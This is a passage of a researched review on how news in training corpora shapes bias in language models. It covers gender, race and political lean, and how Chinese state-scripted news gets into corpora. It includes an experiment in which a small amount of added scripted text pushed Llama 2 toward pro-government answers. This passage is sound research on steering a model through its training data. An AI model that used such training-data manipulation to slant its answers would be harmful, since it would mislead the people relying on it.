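Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, went further and asked how much each document adds to the score. Their main corpus was 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Vectors trained on it scored 1.14 on the science and arts test. They defined the contribution of an article *p* as

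Δ(*p*) = *d*(whole corpus) − *d*(corpus without *p*)

Directly measuring how removing each article changes the WEAT score would mean training 1.4 million new sets of vectors, so the researchers estimated it. The training algorithm, GloVe, starts from a table of how often words appear near one another. The table for the whole corpus is the sum of the tables for the individual articles, so one article's contribution is easy to subtract. They then used an influence function, a statistical approximation, to estimate how the finished vectors would shift without that article, based on the slope and curvature of the penalty that training minimises. Putting the shifted vectors into the WEAT formula gives the estimated new score.

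Most articles had almost no effect. To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed the articles with the largest predicted effects, in sets of 100 to 10,000, and after each removal trained five new sets of vectors on the remaining articles. They did the same with a smaller corpus, the Simple English Wikipedia, and also tried word2vec, the algorithm used to make the Google News vectors. The table shows the results of removing the documents that contributed most to the score.

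| Corpus and algorithm | Documents removed | Share of corpus | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, GloVe | 1,000 | 0.07% | Fell from 1.14 to below zero |
| *New York Times*, word2vec | 10,000 | 0.7% | Fell from 1.35 to 0.11 |
| Simple English Wikipedia, GloVe | 10 | 0.03% | Fell by 40% |
| Simple English Wikipedia, GloVe | 300 | 1% | Fell by 187%, to below zero |

This is much stronger evidence than the census comparison, because it changes the text and measures the result. The old and new vectors differed only in the articles left out and in the random starting point of training. Removing 10,000 *New York Times* articles at random made no significant difference, although that is ten times as many as it took to reverse the score. Removing the articles with the opposite influence raised the score. In every setup, the predictions closely matched the scores after retraining.

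Many of the influential articles that raised the score were about male scientists and engineers, such as an obituary headed "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory". Another listed 60 new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men. One that lowered the score was headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". An obituary reflects who could become an astronomer half a century earlier, so a model trained on a news archive can learn outdated associations even if every article in it is accurate.

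Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a search for articles that mention "he" near "physics" would have missed them. In the Wikipedia corpus, a simpler method based on word counts picked out ten documents that lowered the score by only 4%.

The 0.07% figure partly reflects a weakness in the test. Rare words have less stable vectors, because a few articles supply much of the evidence about how people use them. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and many of the influential articles contained one or the other. Removing a thousand well-chosen articles can therefore move the vectors of a few rare words and flip the average, while leaving the newspaper's other associations mostly unchanged. Brunet and colleagues found that removing 10,000 articles also shifted a second measure of gender bias, but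 they applied that measure to the same word lists.

### How model-written news differs from the original reporting

*Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show similar biases when they write whole articles. The researchers gave seven models headlines from *The New York Times* and Reuters, and compared the resulting articles with the originals. The models included GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and an early version of ChatGPT, all long superseded. Headlines often leave out who was involved, so the models had to fill in the people from what they had learned in training.

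One measure was the share of gendered words that referred to women. On average, this share differed from the original article's, in either direction, by 15 percentage points in ChatGPT's articles and 32 points in GPT-2's. When the original contained words for women, the share was lower in ChatGPT's version 57% of the time and in Grover's 74% of the time, the highest rate among the seven models.

The 57% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It excludes originals with no words for women, where a model could only have kept the share of those words at zero or raised it. So a model that chose the people in a story at random, without favouring men, might also score above 50%.

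The figures on race are easier to interpret because they average increases and decreases. ChatGPT raised the share of race-related words that referred to White people by 2.4 percentage points and lowered the share for Black people by 1.9. Grover raised the first by 20 points and lowered the second by 12. The results on tone were less clear. When the original article had sentences about women, ChatGPT wrote about women more negatively than the journalists had in only 40% of cases.

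Fang and colleagues treated articles from the two news organisations as a stand-in for unbiased writing. Brunet's experiment suggests that the *Times* is itself biased, since models can learn stereotypes from its archive. The comparison measures the bias that models add to that of the news organisations, and would miss any bias they share. Some of the models may also have seen the original articles in training. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) guards against this by using only *New York Times* articles published after the release of the six models it examines.

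### Newer models and real workforce figures

The objection about real job shares also applies to language models, and age is a good way to test it. US census figures show no systematic age gap between men and women in the workforce, but *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that language models associate women with youth. The study measured how strongly GPT-2 linked each of 3,495 occupations and social roles with men and with older ages. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models showed the same pattern. The models' training text came from Google News, Reddit, Wikipedia, Twitter and other sources, so the result isn't specific to news.

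Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names matched for popularity and perceived age. For the same occupation, ChatGPT made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience. The census doesn't give ages by gender for each occupation, so women may really be slightly younger in some of them. But accurate reporting on the workforce as a whole seems unlikely to have taught the model that women are younger.

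Other departures from the workforce figures look more like effects of post-training. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models invent over 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations. For a typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 came close. That exaggerates real imbalances, but in 16% of cases the models reversed the majority, usually by making a mostly male occupation mostly female. In Gemini 2.5's output, 78% of engineers were women, compared with 15% in reality.

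van der Linden and colleagues attribute reversals like this to developers' efforts to increase diversity. The same model still made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. A finished model's answers may therefore show a stereotype from the training text in one occupation and an overcorrection in the next, and neither figure reveals what the news in its corpus was like.

### Tracing a modern model's output to documents

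Repeating the *New York Times* experiment on a modern model would be far more expensive, because the model's training corpus may hold billions of documents. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the influence of documents without retraining the model to check their estimates.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the influence function on grammar and factual knowledge by retraining small models similar to GPT-2 on controlled selections of text. The documents that the methods flagged were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property in question. This could mean that the methods are sometimes wrong, or that models learn from indirect evidence, as the vectors did from articles with only synonyms. Either way, when a method flags a news article as influential, further testing is needed to establish whether the article affected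 the model.

Some researchers instead compare a model's output with counts from its training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) does this with Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. It counts how often 15 occupations appear with men and with women in the example conversations used in post-training, and most appear mainly with men. It then tests whether each occupation's ratio of men to women predicts the genders in the stories the model writes. This can help separate what post-training adds from what the base model had already learned from news and other text.

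Such counts may not predict individual answers well. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines speech translation systems, which often have to choose between a masculine and a feminine form. Their training data leaned masculine overall, and so did their output, but the systems did not simply give each term the gender it had most often in the data. Balancing the examples for one occupation therefore might not change how a system translates it.

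## Partisan news and the political lean of models

Researchers can test the effect of political lean more directly than that of most biases, by training one copy of a model on left-leaning news and another on right-leaning news, then asking both the same questions. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2 in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Both models are long superseded, but the experiment still matters because, like the one with *New York Times* articles, it changed the training text, whereas the larger studies of recent models only compare finished models with their training corpora.

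### Training on left-leaning and right-leaning news

Feng and colleagues built six corpora of about the same size. Three held news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, sorted by the ratings of AllSides, a company that grades the political lean of news sources. The other three held Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. The researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. They then continued pretraining each model on one corpus at a time.

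The researchers measured the models' lean with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Respondents agree, strongly agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each statement, and their answers produce two scores between −10 and 10. The first score places them on an economic scale from left to right, and the second on a social scale from liberal to conservative.

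RoBERTa fills in missing words but can't write replies, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and a second program classified whether the response agreed with it.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The table gives the average size of the shift for RoBERTa.

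| Added text | Shift in social score | Shift in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |

The largest shift that Feng and colleagues single out came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, news moved the social score by about 3% of the 20-point scale, much less than Reddit posts did, and the economic score by about 4.5%, more than Reddit posts did. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to either extreme.

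Partisan news can change a model's political lean, though a modest amount of further training on it changes the lean only a little. Feng and colleagues suggest that the lean from the original pretraining is hard to shift. If so, the mix of text in the original corpus matters more than anything a developer adds afterwards, but they didn't vary that mix in their experiment.

They also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. The shift did not always match the political lean of the text. For example, RoBERTa was further left on economics when trained on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than when trained on the earlier ones.

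### What the partisan models got wrong

Feng and colleagues then trained each version of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy on one of the hate speech tests stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%. On misinformation, the original model scored 88.8%, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6% and the version trained on right-leaning news 86.5%. Only the last score differed significantly from the original model's.

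The differences were larger for particular groups and outlets. These are the scores, out of 100, for the two versions trained on news.

| Test material | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Hate speech against Muslims | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Hate speech against LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Hate speech against Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 |
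| Hate speech against men | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Misinformation, CNN | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Misinformation, *Guardian* | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| Misinformation, Fox News | 93.1 | 88.5 |
| Misinformation, *Washington Examiner* | 92.9 | 85.7 |

Each version was better at judging material from the other side's outlets. For example, the versions trained on right-leaning text accepted a false passage about Trump's claims of a crime epidemic, which the left-trained versions flagged. The left-trained versions accepted a false passage about Bernie Sanders's claims on water bills in Flint, Michigan, which the right-trained versions flagged.

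For the two news versions, this pattern held or the scores tied at all ten outlets in the test. But some of the gaps come from very few articles. Every score for the *Washington Examiner* is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the test included only 28 items from that paper and that two of them produced the gap. The versions trained on Reddit posts don't follow the pattern consistently. On Fox News, the right-trained one scored higher than the left-trained one, 92.0 to 89.7.

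The model trained on right-leaning news scored lower in the table on hate speech against Black people and Muslims because it raised more false alarms. It caught slightly more of the hate speech than the other model did, 85.3% compared with 84.7% for Black people and 85.4% compared with 85.1% for Muslims. The clearest difference in what the models missed was for Christians, where the model trained on right-leaning news caught 81.7% of the hate speech and the other model caught 74.1%.

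### Political questionnaires and other tests of lean

A person has political views before taking the Political Compass, but a language model may answer a statement differently when it is paraphrased. Feng and colleagues tried several paraphrases and prompts and found the models' answers only moderately stable. They also list criticisms of the questionnaire, including unclear scoring, vague statements and a bias towards libertarian results. Its statements mostly concern Western debates.

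Forced choices are another weakness, since people rarely ask a chatbot to pick from fixed answers. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) cite work by Paul Röttger and colleagues which found that models may respond differently when they can answer freely. Xu and colleagues still used two-way choices, and they point out that some real uses, such as voting advice, require them.

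*Large Means Left* is one of three studies from 2025 that tested newer models in other ways. It used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a user's answers with the positions of political parties. All the open models in the study leaned left, and the more powerful ones leaned further, regardless of where in the world they came from. The Wahl-O-Mat is still a questionnaire, but it covers concrete policies on which the parties have taken a position.

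*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured how positively models rated text about particular politicians, rather than asking the models for opinions. Politicians from left-libertarian parties got more positive ratings and those from right-authoritarian parties more negative ones, while centrist parties also did well. In English, the larger model showed a stronger bias. Bias against far-right politicians was the most consistent result, although a small Llama 3 model showed no significant bias against them in Arabic. Unstable opinions can't easily explain these findings, because the models were doing an ordinary classification task that people use to analyse news.

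The third test is the closest to how people use models to read the news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models news reports from centrist outlets on 1,018 political events and asked for neutral summaries. It then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning reports. Gemini's summaries were further to the right than those of the other models, and GPT's were slightly to the left. For all four models, the better summaries were closer to the left-leaning reports. Since each model was given the source article, a difference between the models must come from training. The rankings are only relative, so they don't show that Gemini's summaries favour the right.

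Taken together, these tests make it fairly likely that many recent models lean left, but how far they lean depends on the model and the task. The tests do not identify the cause of the lean.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning text

To look for a source of the models' political lean, Ceron and colleagues took random samples from the corpora behind three families of open models, OLMo, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these families because the corpora share little text. Language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including nonpolitical text.

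In the first version of the study, from 2025, 4.2% of the documents in Dolma, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. A revised version uses a new classifier and the corpora behind OLMo 3:

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining corpus | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
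| Falcon 2, pretraining corpus | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining corpus | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, better and worse replies | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The last two rows show post-training data, which had less political text but a stronger imbalance. In the conversations used for OLMo 2, the ratio was about 12. For the main OLMo corpus, the ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.8 between the two versions of the study. The corpus and the classifier both changed, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is real.

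Left- and right-leaning documents cover many of the same subjects, including the federal government, climate policy and relations with China. In some of the corpora, though, left-leaning documents more often cover minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, while right-leaning documents more often cover taxation, Christianity, gun laws and abortion law.

On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, usually mistaking the rest for neutral. Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted left-leaning text. The classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. It probably makes this error less often with recipes and product pages, but when only 6% of a corpus counts as political, even a low error rate could distort the ratio.

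Using one language model to measure the politics of another's training text is also risky. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements with a party's name attached were positive or negative. The people were biased only when the named party was extreme, while the models were also biased when it was centre-left or centre-right.

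Ceron and colleagues therefore ran a second check that doesn't need a classifier, matching web addresses to a list of US news outlets with a known lean. Among documents from left-leaning or right-leaning outlets, the left-leaning ones supplied 85.9% in the main OLMo 3 corpus and 79.9% in the Falcon 2 corpus. The first version of the study weighted these counts and found a smaller share, 59% to 65%. All these figures show more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

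The same check suggests that well-known newspapers supply only part of the left-leaning text. The OLMo 2 sample had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets on the list and 12,790 that the classifier labeled left-leaning. Even if the classifier gave that label to every document from those outlets, they would supply only about a fifth of the total. For right-leaning text, the limit is about a tenth (486 out of 4,644). The list is based on 94 heavily visited outlets, so it leaves out smaller newspapers and copies of articles on other sites. Still, much of the political text in these corpora may not be journalism.

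### Comparing a corpus with its model

Ceron and colleagues next asked whether the models take the same positions as their training text. They used eight broad policies and counted the documents that support each one (*S*) and oppose it (*O*). The corpus's stance on a policy is

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

This is 1 if every document with a position supports the policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if they are evenly split. In the sample from Dolma, 4,219 documents supported a "liberal society", which includes civil rights and gender equality, and 1,137 opposed it. The stance is (4,219 − 1,137) / (4,219 + 1,137) = 3,082 / 5,356, or about 0.58. The same calculation gives these scores for all eight policies:

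| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance | Support counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | left |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | left |
| Social welfare | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | left |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | left |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | right |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | right |
| Free-market economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | right |
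| Budget cuts and debt reduction | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | right |

For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. To reduce the effect of wording, they combined six versions of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is

stance = average of *a* × *r* over the statements about that policy

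Here *r* runs from −1 (the model always disagrees) to 1 (it always agrees), and *a* is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose a model's *r* is 0.8 for a statement in favour of free childcare and −0.4 for one in favour of cutting unemployment benefits. Based on these two statements, its stance on social welfare is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

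The average correlation between the models' stances and those of their training text was 0.88, close to the 0.87 in the first version. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main corpus, and 0.96 after training on example conversations. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave many unusable answers.

The choice of policies explains much of this correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that models follow their corpora closely from one policy to the next. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing. A corpus that leans left on everything will have positive scores on the left-wing policies and negative scores on the right-wing ones, and so will any model that leans left. A model that scored 0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing policy would have a correlation of 0.93 with the table's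 scores, even though its scores would not differ between policies on the same side.

The correlation is good evidence that the corpora and the models lean the same way, but much weaker evidence that the models learned their positions from those corpora. Most of the corpora and most of the models have only a weak stance on law and order, which slightly supports a closer match. But the study covers only eight policies, and all the corpora lean in the same direction on each of them, so there is no right-leaning corpus for comparison. Ceron and colleagues call the correlations "associative rather than causal".

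### A comparison using US Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32 US Supreme Court cases on topics such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had given their opinion on each case in an earlier survey. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

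The researchers asked eight models the survey questions and collected 30 answers per case from each. They searched five training corpora for documents about each case. For a case on lethal injection, for example, they searched Dolma for terms such as "capital punishment" and found 206 documents. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour).

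The positions of two early OLMo models correlated with those of the documents in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. A further test confirmed that the models matched the corpus significantly more closely than they matched people.

This is better evidence than the correlation across eight policies. If the OLMo models leaned left on everything, they would probably have matched Democrats too, and they didn't. But most of the models also matched corpora they may not have learned from. GPT-4o, for example, matched Dolma and two other public corpora, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what text it used. Perhaps its training text resembles those corpora, or perhaps the method produces a match between almost any model and any large collection of web text.

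Llama 3 70B's ratings could produce such a match by themselves. If it tends to rate documents as supporting a decision when language models usually agree with that decision, the corpus will look more like the models than it is. On 80 documents that people also rated, the rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.68, which is not high enough to rule out this error. Llama 3 70B was also one of the models tested, and it matched Democrats (0.48) about as well as it matched its approximate training corpus (0.53).

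### The dispute over a left-leaning press

Conservative critics argue that language models lean left because they learned from a press that leans left, and several of these findings support them. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every corpus they sampled, and documents from left-leaning outlets far outnumbered those from right-leaning ones. Quality filters can add to this imbalance when their developers use large newspapers as examples of good writing. The OLMo 3 base model leaned left before post-training, and Feng and colleagues showed that training on partisan news can shift a model's political lean.

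This argument is weakest on the role of the press. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score more than twice as much as news did, although news had the larger effect on its economic score. Well-known left-leaning outlets supplied at most a fifth of the left-leaning documents in the OLMo 2 sample. Forums, blogs and campaign sites may matter more than newspapers. Much of what people write there may plausibly repeat or respond to the news, but this is hard to measure.

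Others blame post-training, in which the developer's staff and contractors decide what a good answer looks like. The evidence for this is mixed. OLMo 3's post-training text was more lopsided than its pretraining text, and the example conversations took significantly stronger positions on five of the eight policies. But the correlation with the model's stances rose only slightly after this stage, and Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' positions and their post-training data.

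Those results come from open models, whose post-training data researchers can inspect. They may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers can put far more work into political answers. The difference between GPT's and Gemini's news summaries suggests that developers' choices have an effect, though those choices include the selection of pretraining text. *Large Means Left* found the same lean in models of different origins, which is some evidence that the politics of one company or country don't explain all of it.

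Post-training can also produce a lean that nobody intended. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score possible replies during post-training. They trained some on data meant only to teach the difference between true and false statements, and excluded explicitly political content. These models still tended to score left-leaning statements higher. Differences in writing style, such as more negative words in false statements, didn't explain most of this lean.

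That result may have occurred because accurate statements in the data happened to support left-wing positions. Or the models may have already learned to associate left-wing views with accuracy, perhaps from a press that presents its own views as fact. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

A count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents is a poor measure of bias. In the Dolma sample, four times as many documents supported environmental protection as opposed it. If the supporting documents mostly report climate research correctly, adding opposing ones until the numbers match could make a model less accurate. Questions of value, such as how high taxes should be, have no correct answer, so an imbalance on them is harder to defend. Ceron and colleagues want developers to publish what their corpora contain, but they don't recommend equal numbers of documents on each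 side. They leave the relation between political stance and accuracy to later research.

The most direct test would be to pretrain two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their news, then give both the same post-training. Xu and colleagues note that pretraining experiments are very expensive, which is why researchers mostly add partisan text to an existing model or look for correlations.

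## Chinese state media in training data

The Chinese government writes some of the news that Chinese newspapers print. Its Publicity Department and other central bodies send out scripts, and dozens of party and commercial papers may publish the same text on the same day. Researchers who have collected these articles can recognise the government's wording elsewhere, including in a training corpus. Partisan news in the United States is harder to trace because no single office writes it.

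Waight and colleagues traced state-coordinated media from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. Their paper, which *Nature* published in May 2026, combines six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They accept that each result could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. None of the studies uses web search, so they test what models learned in training rather than what they retrieved.

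### Scripted news in an open corpus

The researchers started with two collections of articles. The larger had 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department.

They looked for the same wording in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. That part has 189 million documents. Web pages include menus and adverts and may quote only part of an article, so the researchers measured overlap rather than searching for exact copies. They counted every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of documents *A* and *B* is

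cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are how many times run *i* occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they have the same runs in the same proportions. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Suppose an article has 100 different runs and a web page has 400, each occurring once. If they share 40 runs, two fifths of the article's total, the result is 40 / (10 × 20) = 0.2.

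Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs of documents. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

The search found 3.1 million matching documents. The table compares their share of the Chinese-language documents with three other shares.

| Documents | Share |
|---|---|
| Match state-coordinated media | 1.64% |
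| Come from Chinese government or court sites | 1.65% |
| Match an article in Chinese-language Wikipedia | 0.13% |
| Come from Wikipedia itself | 0.04% |

CulturaX has about 12 times as many documents that match state-coordinated wording as documents that match Wikipedia's text. This is the fairest comparison because both counts use the same method and collections of similar size.

The share is much higher among documents that name Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. Among documents about football or the weather, it is about the same as the overall rate.

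Only 12% of the matching documents come from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include the news agency Xinhua and a site owned by the Beijing party committee, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The 12% is probably too low, because the researchers' list of 3,383 news sites must have gaps. A developer who removed every site on the list would still keep most of the matching text.

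Most of these pages share only passages with an article, and many combine several unrelated pieces. Waight and colleagues think the overlap comes mainly from official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese web, and less often from direct copies of scripted articles. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the government's wording has spread, and the share of complete government articles must be smaller. But the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes. The researchers found more matches when they searched a sample of CulturaX for text from 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 television news transcripts.

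### Memorised phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so finding state media in CulturaX doesn't prove that ChatGPT or Claude learned from it. The researchers therefore tested the models for memorisation, using 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

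They counted the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the continuation into the real ending, then divided by the length of the longer one. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now superseded, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. Their rates for the ordinary phrases were no higher, and several of those phrases were disclaimers that websites attach to reprinted articles.

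Official slogans might simply be easy to guess. To test this, the researchers searched a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents for each ten-word opening and calculated the entropy of what followed:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of cases in which continuation *i* followed the opening. Entropy is zero if the opening always continues the same way, and rises as the continuations become more varied. Entropy was zero for 6.5% of the state openings, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The median entropy was 0.84 for state openings and 0.002 for ordinary ones. So the state phrases were harder to guess, but the models still completed them at least as often as the ordinary ones.

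A model could have learned a slogan from almost any Chinese website, so the researchers also looked for signs that the models had been trained on whole articles. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The models nearly reproduced the second half in 50 cases, covering 37 different passages. GPT-4, for example, continued a report on China's May 2015 interest rate cut in almost the original words, with the correct new rates.

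Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50 near-copies, the most of any model, but that is only 0.4% of the passages. The researchers wanted to show that the training data included scripted articles, and did not try to estimate how many. Eight of the 50 are weaker evidence because they come from Xi Jinping's condolence telegrams after a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. Such telegrams follow a formula, so a model might come close to one without having seen it. The rest still make it very likely that these companies' models learned from scripted news or copies of it, but they don't show that it changed the models' answers.

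### Adding scripted news to an open model

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, partly because its original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained three versions of it on different Chinese text:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
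- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, with documents that resembled state-coordinated media removed

Each version then received the same short post-training in English so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new version's answer about half the time.

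After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. At up to 512 tokens each, these examples totalled at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of an ordinary training corpus. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table gives the translated replies to the question "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples.

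| Added text | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "China is an autocratic country" |
| General web text | "China is an autocratic state" |
| Unscripted state news | Not an autocracy, but a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | "China is a democratic country" |

This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the three versions differed only in the added text. The scripted and unscripted articles both came from state-controlled Chinese newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years, so neither the language nor the general subject can explain the extra effect of the scripts. The match in subject is only approximate, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics".

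Single answers can be misleading, so the evidence for an effect is the average over all 144 questions. For example, when asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the version trained on general web text answered that they are and that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted state news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

The added text also affected answers in other languages. Scripted news had the largest effect in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles, followed by traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), Japanese and Korean, in that order. Each shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than the one before. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones. So if state media has influenced a commercial model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, which outsiders can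 check.

### How far the experiment applies to commercial models

One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the experiment was unlike real training. A commercial model is trained on a huge mixture in which government text is a small part, alongside neutral and hostile text. Llama 2 13B is small, and the added news was nearly all of one kind, so the referee was not surprised that the model's answers came to reflect the views in that news.

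Waight and colleagues replied that the CulturaX figures show government wording is not a small part of the text on China's leaders and institutions. They also pointed out that the model's English post-training came after it had learned from the scripted news. But they agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, and that nobody can test it properly without access to a company's own training.

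The experiment also trained Llama 2 on the scripted news after all of its original pretraining, whereas a commercial corpus would mix it in with everything else. Text that comes late in training tends to affect a model more, because each new adjustment to the weights can overwrite earlier ones. This could explain why so little text had such a large effect, so the 80% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. It can't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than the other two kinds of text, which came equally late.

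The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results, so the effect is less likely to be specific to one model. But the second model is even smaller than the first, so the objection about size remains. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a company that does extensive post-training in Chinese might reduce it further.

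### The same questions in Chinese and English

The researchers next tested the prediction about language on commercial models, starting with GPT-3.5, which was then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. After registering their plan, they asked it the same questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's parliament, is a "rubber stamp".

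Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared the answers. To hide each answer's original language, the researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both appeared in Chinese or both in English. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what random guessing would produce.

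The second figure makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 was just more polite in Chinese or that translation made its answers sound warmer, since either should also have made the Chinese answers more favourable to other countries. That figure is an average, though, and the Chinese answers were more favourable on some of these questions and less favourable on others.

To cover more models, the researchers used LLM judges and a slightly different set of questions. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models, and Claude 3 Opus judged the Anthropic models. These are the results for questions about China.

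| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
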